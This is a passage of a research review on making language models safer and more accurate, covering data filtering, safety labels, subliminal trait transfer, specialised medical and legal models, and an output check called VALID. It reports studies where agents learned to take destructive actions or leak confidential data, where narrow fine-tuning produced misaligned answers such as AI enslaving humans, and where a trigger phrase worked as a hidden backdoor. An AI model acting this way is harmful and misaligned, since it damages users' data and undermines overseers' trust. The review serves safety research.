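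The loss may be narrower, because the acceptable questions used to measure accuracy included some about harmful side effects, which the model could no longer have learned. If those made up a third of the test, and the model failed all of them while answering the rest as well as before, accuracy would have fallen to about 49%. The missing side-effect answers could therefore account for the entire drop. This would be a shifted failure, because a model that can no longer help someone cause heart failure also can't warn a patient that a drug might cause it.

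The strict filter that O'Brien and colleagues applied to biology was closer to this second kind of removal. It selected documents by their vocabulary, not their harmfulness, so it removed many of the facts that a model could have used to work out the rest. This may be one reason their models lacked the knowledge the filter targeted.

MedSafetyWorld makes composition unusually easy. Its training text stated each basic relation in 1,400 wordings, whereas a dangerous fact in real text may appear only a few times. Real harmful tasks also usually require more than reversing one statement. The experiment shows that filtering can fail in this way, but its success rates don't indicate how often a real model would produce harmful answers from clean data.

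### Keeping unsafe material and marking it

Li and colleagues proposed adding safety judgements to the pretraining text instead of relying on clean data alone. They split each document into passages of up to about 100 words, and a small classifier labelled each passage as safe or unsafe. They inserted each label into the text immediately after its passage. After unsafe passages, they also added an end-of-text marker so the model would learn to stop there. They fine-tuned the model on answers with the same kind of labels.

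In MedSafetyWorld, combining this method with deleting the forbidden statements cut the attacks' success rates to 7.6% during use and 2.2% after fine-tuning, with 75.0% accuracy on acceptable questions. The model could still have worked out the forbidden answers, but it had learned to check its own text as it wrote. One form of the attack during use succeeded 44.2% of the time when the labels appeared only in the fine-tuning data, compared with 7.6% when they also appeared in pretraining.

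Another experiment used real text, with a 1.7-billion-parameter model pretrained on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages. In one test that attacked the models with harmful requests, the ordinary model gave harmful replies 64.2% of the time. Labels in post-training alone reduced this to 17.7%, and labels in both pretraining and post-training reduced it to 7.5%. Labels in pretraining alone did not help (65.5%), probably because the model stopped using them once post-training had taught it a different format. The method barely affected general ability.

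The protection depends on the developer keeping control of the model. In fine-tuning tests, Li and colleagues mixed a few of their own labelled examples into the attacker's data and prompted the model to begin with a safety label. The rate of harmful replies was then 0% after harmless fine-tuning and 7.0% after hostile fine-tuning, compared with 20.8% and 79.5% without these two measures. Anyone who downloads the weights can omit both measures, just as they can omit activation steering.

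Sundara Rajan and colleagues also kept the unsafe data, but tried to confine what the model learned from it to a removable part. For a training picture of a dark assault rifle lying on sand, one part of the model received the words "an assault rifle" and another received "a dark object resting on sand". After training, they removed the first part. The remaining model drew restricted items for 13.3% of the prompts that asked for them, compared with 5.9% for the model trained without restricted images. But it recovered about 60% of the lost quality on one benchmark and about 30% on another.

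### Traits that pass through clean-looking data

A model can also pick up a trait that no reader would notice in its training data. Cloud and colleagues first reported this effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025, in models trained on data that another model had written and that never mentioned the trait. In *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) reproduced it with preferences for animals. They trained a "teacher" model to favour one animal, had it write short sequences of numbers and discarded any sequence that contained anything else. They then fine-tuned a "student" model on the numbers and asked it for its favourite animal. In many of the combinations of model and animal they tried, the student named the teacher's favourite more often than it had before fine-tuning.

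The effect is not limited to numbers. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports that animal preferences passed from teacher models to student models in all eight new kinds of fine-tuning task tested.

A filter for harmful content would not flag such data. Weckbecker and colleagues therefore tested attribution, which estimates how much each training example contributed to a particular behaviour, regardless of what the example contains. The best of their three methods removed a good part of the effect when they excluded individual tokens from training. Removing whole examples was less reliable, and results varied with the model and the preferred animal. With one model, filtering worked much better against a preference for dogs than against a preference for elephants.

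A simpler method usually worked better. It compares teachers with different preferences and finds the roughly one in ten tokens where their outputs differ. But a developer can't build those comparison teachers without some idea of which hidden trait to look for.

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the effect is fragile. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original model unchanged. Animal preferences passed to the student model only when the add-on was of intermediate size, and the transfer disappeared when the researchers fine-tuned the whole model.

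The effect also depended on the prompt. One student model named wolves in 8.9% of its answers before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, it did so in 50.4% of answers when the test used the same system prompt as the fine-tuning, and in 12.9% with no system prompt. OpenAI's models showed the effect reliably in the original experiments, but Nief and colleagues could not check whether the same limits apply to them because OpenAI does not publish how its fine-tuning service works.

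### Harmful habits in agent data

A preference for wolves is harmless, but developers also use one model's output to train others as agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, tested whether a dangerous behavior could pass between agents. They trained a teacher to delete files and accounts instead of archiving or suspending them. The teacher then wrote plans for tasks that didn't require deletion, such as reading files and writing reports. They used a keyword filter to discard every plan that mentioned deletion or anything similar, then trained a student on the rest.

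The researchers gave the student 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with an account with unusual login activity. The student chose a destructive action first in 35.5% of trials, compared with 1.2% for the same model before fine-tuning. The rates in the three training runs were 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8%, so the average is only a rough guide.

Part of this increase came from the form of the training plans, which were short and went straight to an action. Students learned to do the same. A student whose teacher had learned to take reversible actions in the same format chose a destructive action in 6.9% of trials. When the agents could investigate before acting and software carried out their choices, the biased student irreversibly destroyed something in 33.9% of attempts, compared with 11.2% for the student with the reversible teacher and 6.4% for the original model. When a task explicitly forbade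 destruction, the students nearly always obeyed.

Dang and colleagues also had another language model audit the filtered plans. It removed one of 1,200, and students trained on the rest averaged 41.8%, no lower than before. The researchers could not find how the habit passed from teacher to student. One possibility is the filter itself, which removed between 39% and 84% of the biased teacher's plans but almost none of the control teachers' plans. The set of remaining tasks might carry information that no single plan contains. But the habit also passed between larger models whose plans the filter mostly kept, so the filter can't be the whole explanation.

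*Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (Dixit, 2026) found a similar effect when the teacher and student models came from different companies. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash generated roughly 1,000 records of agents at work, in which the agents sometimes shut down other agents' processes or used resources without permission. Dixit fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on these records, and tested each model 1,000 times on a scenario from Anthropic in which an agent has an opportunity to leak confidential information.

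| Fine-tuning data | Leaks |
|---|---|
| None | 4.6% |
| Public examples of tool use | 7.3% |
| Records that Gemini wrote as harmless from the start | 15.5% |
| Records with harmful actions, after their removal | 24.6% |
| Records with harmful actions | 24.9% |

Removing the harmful actions made almost no difference. Even records written as harmless from the start more than tripled the leak rate, and the rate also depended on which model wrote them. Harmless records written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet for the same tasks had a leak rate of 11.0%. Dixit concludes that the instruction to include harmful actions affected each record as a whole, so deleting individual steps could not undo that effect. The experiment did not show which features of the records were responsible.

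The change in behaviour was also narrow. None of the models, including the original, schemed in a separate set of tests for scheming, and blackmail remained below 3% in another Anthropic scenario. Dixit tested only one student model and used a single prompt for each scenario, so the leak rates could differ considerably if the prompts were worded differently. Both agent experiments used LoRA, and neither tested whether the effect would survive fine-tuning of the whole model, which removed the animal preferences in the experiments by Nief and colleagues.

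## Whether specialised models fail less

Developers of specialised models select training data from one field instead of filtering unwanted material out of a broad dataset. Very few train such a model from scratch, because a model needs a great deal of general text to learn to write and reason. Most take a finished general model and either fine-tune it on the field's questions and answers or continue its pretraining on the field's documents.

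### The case for specialising

Specialising a model in medicine might remove its wrong answers about other subjects, but it leaves the ones most likely to hurt a patient. A hospital chatbot that can't discuss tax law can't give bad tax advice, but it could still give a paracetamol dose as fourteen grams instead of four, because both are medical text.

A specialised model also trains more on text from its field. In *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap* (Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues, 2026), a classifier identified 7.3 million medical documents in a collection of 427.7 million German web pages. A model trained only on those documents processes medical text nearly 60 times as often as one trained on the whole collection.

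The extra practice adds no new facts, however. A drug interaction described in only one of the 427.7 million pages is still described in only one of the 7.3 million. The singleton rate among medical facts, on which Kalai and Vempala's lower bound on hallucination depends, therefore stays the same. To lower it, a developer has to add documents that the general collection lacked, such as textbooks or a hospital's own guidelines, or repeat some of the documents it already has.

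General models have room to improve on specialist subjects. Sadi and colleagues' five general models got 57.4% of the specialist questions they attempted wrong, compared with 34.0% of the general ones, and the gap was at least 21 percentage points for every model. But 34 of the 64 specialist questions came from TruthfulQA, a test designed to elicit popular misconceptions, so some of the gap reflects trick questions. Another 14 questions, some specialist and some general, referred to answer options that weren't shown to the models. Without those, the error rates were 54.5% on specialist questions and 28.6% on general ones. The study tested no specialised models, so it can't show whether specialising would have helped.

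### Comparing models with their own relatives

Some widely quoted studies compare old medical models with newer general ones. In *Readable but Not Controllable* (2026), three medical models hallucinated on 44.6% to 57.3% of questions, while the general model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did so on 20.8%. The medical models descend from Llama, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, all older than Llama 3.1. *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim, Jeong et al., 2025) likewise found hallucination rates of around 60% for medical models such as PMC-LLaMA, far above those of advanced general models. Both gaps may only show how quickly general models improved.

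A fairer test compares a specialised model with a general model of the same family and size. Jung and Gonen (2026) did this in *PhantomBench*, using invented terms. They recombined parts of real terms into plausible new ones, such as "hemophilia lymphoma", and discarded any that appeared in a collection of more than two trillion tokens. They then asked the models whether each term existed, what it meant, when it originated and where it was discovered. Since an invented term has no true meaning or history, they counted every reply that did not abstain as a hallucination. They tested the specialised models on about 1,000 invented terms from their own field.

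| Field | General model | Hallucination rate | Specialised model | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Gemma 3 4B | 90.1% | MedGemma 4B | 47.2% |
| Medicine | Mistral 7B | 66.8% | BioMistral 7B | 76.0% |
| Law | Mistral 7B | 63.8% | SaulLM 7B | 89.7% |

Specialisation roughly halved the rate for one pair and raised it for the other two. The experiment does not explain the difference, but work by Kang and colleagues suggests that a likely cause is how the fine-tuning data handles unfamiliar questions. A legal dataset that answers every question confidently could teach a model to explain made-up legal terms.

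MedGemma's lower rate may also come with more refusals to explain real terms. Among the general models that Jung and Gonen tested, those that most often declined to explain invented terms also tended to decline more often on real ones. They did not check whether this holds for the specialised models. Of the 64 abstaining replies they read from various models, 11 still contained a false statement about something related.

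On tests of medical knowledge, specialised models more often score higher than general ones. In *Medmarks*, Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) compared 61 models on 30 medical benchmarks and scored each by its win rate, a measure of how well it did against the others. On the benchmarks with checkable answers, MedGemma, a medical version of Gemma 3, scored higher than Gemma 3 at both four billion parameters (0.378 against 0.321) and 27 billion (0.502 against 0.461). Baichuan-M3, a much larger medical model, scored slightly below its general base model on those benchmarks (0.598 against 0.603) but above it on open-ended questions (0.568 against 0.516).

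The advantage appears to shrink as models grow. In *Evaluating Multi-Turn Multimodal Diagnostic Reasoning on Challenging Real-World Clinical Cases* (2026), the smaller MedGemma made fewer completely wrong diagnoses than Gemma 3 in all eight specialties, but the larger MedGemma had no advantage in nephrology, neurology or radiology. A newer general model can also outperform a specialised one. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that medical training improved two models by about 17% and 20% over their base models, yet Qwen3-8B, with no medical tuning, had the highest average score of the models compared.

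*Benchmarking VLM Medical Hallucination across 5 Modalities* (2026) compared two general models with medical ones, LLaVA-1.5 with LLaVA-Med and Qwen3-VL with MedGemma. The general model did better on every type of image in both comparisons. However, Qwen3-VL and MedGemma come from different companies, so they differ in much more than medical training.

### Specialised knowledge or a good library

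Specialisation may mainly improve a model's recall of facts in its field, which matters less when the model can look things up. *MedMeta* (2026) tested this by having MedGemma and Gemma write the conclusions of medical reviews. Without source material, automatic judges rated MedGemma's conclusions significantly higher. When both models had source material, neither the automatic judges nor human experts found a significant difference.

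Commercial legal research tools combine both approaches. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) tested several of them and GPT-4 on more than 200 open-ended legal questions fixed in advance. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) gives the hallucination rates as 17% for Lexis+ AI, 33% for Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and 43% for GPT-4. Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial*, the researchers' own summary, gives a rate of over 17% for a third product, Ask Practical Law AI.

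These tools retrieve legal documents before answering, and retrieval alone might account for the whole improvement, so the results can't show whether training on legal text helped. The tests date from May 2024, and both the products and general models have changed since then. Even the best tool gave a false answer to about one question in six, so its errors are far too frequent to count as rare-path failures.

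### Errors that specialising moves

A model's average score can rise even as it starts making new errors, so it matters which errors specialising removes and which it adds. Doll and colleagues examined both. They continued pretraining three general models on their German medical documents, which weakened the models' ability to follow instructions. To restore it, they blended each new model's weights with those of the original. Average accuracy on German medical questions rose from 49.7% to 56.5% for Mistral 7B, from 59.1% to 65.3% for Qwen2.5 7B, and from 71.9% to 74.9% for Mistral Small, which has 24 billion parameters.

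GPT-4.1 then checked each model's replies to 216 medical questions for specific faults. In both 7B families, hallucinations became less common after specialisation, and contradictions and overconfident statements fell sharply. But the specialised Mistral 7B mixed languages in 207 replies, up from 12 for the original. Its spelling errors also rose from 85 to 125, while the Qwen model's fell from 118 to 41. Both 7B models became wordier, probably because the medical documents were wordy. The largest model's faults barely changed, and in direct comparisons another automatic judge rated the original above the specialised version.

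A German patient would notice a reply that switches languages, so this failure is easier to catch than a wrong dose. A test of medical knowledge would still miss it, because the same model's accuracy on the multiple-choice questions went up. Each model gave only 216 replies, which is too few for the fault counts to show rare-path failures.

Overconfidence fell in the German models but rose in UltraMedical, a medical version of Llama-3.1-8B. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (Keng and Sun, 2026) compared UltraMedical with the general model on notes from patients' health records. When the models had to choose the right definition of a medical term from five options, the general model scored 76.1% and UltraMedical 74.1%, a difference that could be chance. When they had to decide whether a word was jargon in its context, on an equal mix of jargon and ordinary words, the general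 model scored 58.8% and UltraMedical 53.1%, barely better than guessing.

UltraMedical was wrong on 368 items that the general model got right, and in 367 of these it labelled an ordinary word as jargon. It classed words such as "tablet" and "addiction" as technical terms because they appeared in a clinical note. UltraMedical was also more often wrong when it was highly confident.

Keng and Sun traced the bias to parts of the network that already existed in the general model. Fine-tuning had given too much influence to some parts that pushed the model towards answering "jargon". When the researchers adjusted each part's influence without retraining any of them, UltraMedical's score on the second test rose by three points. The adjustment corrected 270 of its false alarms but made it miss 146 real jargon terms that it had previously recognised.

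The comparison can't establish that medical text itself caused the bias, because UltraMedical's training differed from the general model's in other ways. Keng and Sun tried to train a controlled version, but the results were too unreliable to use. Warner and colleagues noticed a milder side effect in medical models, which tended to ignore instructions about answer format more often than general models did.

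### Harmless fine-tuning and weaker refusals

Narrow training can also change answers unrelated to the field. In an earlier paper, presented in 2024, Qi and different co-authors fine-tuned safety-trained chat models on ordinary instruction datasets, which contained everyday requests with helpful answers and were not meant to affect safety. Afterwards, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful replies to a set of harmful requests rose from about one in twenty to nearly one in three, and Llama-2-7B-Chat's rose from below 1% to about 16%.

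This probably happens because safety training works mainly by changing a reply's opening words, and helpful answers in fine-tuning datasets almost never begin with "I cannot". Each such answer makes the model a little more likely to open any reply with a direct answer, even when the request is dangerous. A medical dataset of questions and direct answers would probably have the same effect.

Specialisation can make harmful replies much more common without a small test detecting the change. Suppose a model starts to comply with a certain harmful request in one of every 10,000 replies, and half of those replies are harmful. If specialisation makes the model start to comply in one of every 100 replies, harmful replies become 100 times as common, at one in 200. An evaluator who draws 100 replies to that request would see no harmful reply about 61% of the time.

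Qi and colleagues found that mixing safety examples into the fine-tuning data reduced the harm but did not fully restore the original level of safety. The dataset for a specialised model therefore needs examples of what the model should refuse, even though these have nothing to do with the field's facts.

### Narrow bad examples and broad misbehaviour

Fine-tuning a model on bad examples in one narrow subject can make it give harmful answers in others. Betley and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which the assistant supplied insecure code without saying so, then asked it open questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, meaning that they expressed or encouraged clearly harmful aims. Some said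 that AI should enslave humans, and others gave dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

The control experiments help to explain the misalignment. Fine-tuning on secure code did not cause it, and neither did fine-tuning on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a computer security class. The code was equally faulty with or without that request, so the faults alone can't be the cause. One interpretation is that the model learned what kind of assistant would secretly give a user faulty code, and then behaved like that assistant in other contexts. The insecure-code model still refused most directly harmful requests, which distinguishes it from a model that has simply stopped refusing.

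On a broader set of questions, only about 6% of its answers were misaligned. Even on the eight selected questions, four answers in five looked normal, so a tester who asked each question once could easily have missed the problem on most of them. In another experiment, the training examples contained insecure code only when the user's message included a trigger phrase. After this training, the model gave misaligned answers almost only when the phrase was present, so an evaluator who did not know the phrase would have found almost no misalignment.

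Later experiments used subjects closer to those that specialised models usually cover. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) produced emergent misalignment by fine-tuning models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or recommendations of dangerous sports. Up to 40% of the answers were misaligned, and the effect appeared even in a model with half a billion parameters. OpenAI researchers found the same pattern that year with wrong advice in several subjects. They linked it to an internal feature associated with unpleasant characters in the training text. Training on a few hundred good examples restored normal behaviour.

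These rates do not carry over to ordinary specialised models, because a real medical dataset with a few mistakes is a much milder case than one made up entirely of bad advice. The experiments do change what counts as careful curation. If the errors in a medical dataset are numerous and consistently harmful to the user, they could also change how the model answers questions about money, relationships or its own aims. A developer who expects only medical errors, and tests the model only on medicine, could miss these changes.

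### Limiting the output instead of the training

To keep a model within its field, a developer can also check each reply before the user sees it, leaving the model unchanged. *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren et al., 2025) introduces a check with a mathematical guarantee that holds for every possible prompt, including deliberate attacks.

Their method, VALID, uses two models. The main model, L, is a capable general one. The guide, G, is a small model trained only on text from the field. When a user sends a prompt x, the software draws a reply y of N tokens from L and accepts it only if

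L(y | x) / G(y) ≤ 2^(kN),

where k is a threshold that the developer chooses. Otherwise it draws again, up to T times, and then declines to answer. The check rejects replies that the main model considers far more likely than the guide does. Both models' probabilities shrink as a reply gets longer, and the gap between them usually widens, so the limit grows with N.

The guarantee follows in two steps. If L(y | x) is more than 2^(kN) × G(y), the software always rejects y, so the user never sees it. If not, each draw produces y with a probability of at most 2^(kN) × G(y), and there are at most T draws. For the combined system M, therefore,

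M(y | x) ≤ T × 2^(kN) × G(y).

The right-hand side does not contain x, because the guide never receives the prompt. A jailbreak might get the main model to write instructions for tax fraud, but it can't raise the probability the guide assigns to them. If the attack makes the main model almost certain to write a particular text, the ratio becomes very large and the software rejects that text.

Suppose a reply has 50 tokens, with k = 2 and a single draw, so the main model's probability per token can average at most four times the guide's. If the guide gives the tokens of an off-topic reply an average probability of 0.01, the bound is (4 × 0.01)^50, or about 10^−70. If it gives the tokens of a medical reply an average of 0.05, the bound is (4 × 0.05)^50, or about 10^−35. If the main model gives each token in both replies a probability of 0.1, each reply has a probability of 10^−50. That exceeds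 the first bound but not the second, so the check blocks only the off-topic reply.

These bounds cover one text at a time, but a developer cares about the total probability of all off-topic replies. Adding up the bounds for every off-topic reply of 50 tokens gives 4^50, or about 10^30, times the total probability that the guide gives to those replies. The result is below 1, and so tells the developer something, only if the guide's total is below about 10^−30. Emde and colleagues note that nobody can calculate this sum in practice, because there are too many possible texts and no exact definition of "off-topic".

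They instead report the largest bound on the probability of any single text in a sample of off-topic answers, and call this a domain certificate. In their example, a system handles ten requests a second and its operator can tolerate one off-topic answer from the sample per year. They suggest a certificate of about one in a billion. The system handles about 315 million requests a year, so that limit would be low enough for a single text. But a sample of 10,000 texts, each just under the limit, could in principle produce about 3,000 off-topic answers a year.

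The researchers tested VALID on medical questions, with Llama-3-8B as the main model. The guide had 184 million parameters and learned from about 200,000 medical questions and answers. The off-topic text consisted of questions and answers on subjects such as geography. With a threshold that wrongly rejected 10% of good medical answers, 95% of the off-topic answers had a bound below one in ten billion.

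Tighter guarantees make the system reject more correct answers. The main model alone scored 73.4% on a medical benchmark. When correct answers counted only if the check accepted them, the score fell to 66.7% with a certificate of one in 100,000 and to 47.7% with one in ten billion. At the stricter level, the system rejected about a third of the main model's correct answers. Using the guide alone would avoid the need for a check, but it answered medical questions much less well than the combined system, so a model trained only on a narrow field can stay on topic and still be of little use there.

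The bound gives almost no protection against wrong medical answers. It is small only when the guide assigns a text very low probability, and a guide trained on medical text assigns fairly high probability to most medical sentences, whether or not they are true. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that the guide usually can't distinguish similar sentences with opposite meanings. The guide scores replies without the question, so it also can't detect when a reply doesn't fit. They give the example of a tax chatbot that replies "Once a year", a good answer to a question about tax returns, when a user asks how often to shower.

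The check is particularly weak against rare-path failures because it rejects a reply only when the main model assigns it a much higher probability than the guide does. Suppose the paracetamol chatbot's replies differ in a single token. The main model gives "four" a probability of almost 1 and "fourteen" one in 10,000, while the less knowledgeable guide gives them 0.5 and one in 1,000. The ratio of the main model's probability to the guide's is about 2 for the right dose and 0.1 for the wrong one, so when the main model does draw "fourteen", the reply passes the check more easily than the correct answer would.
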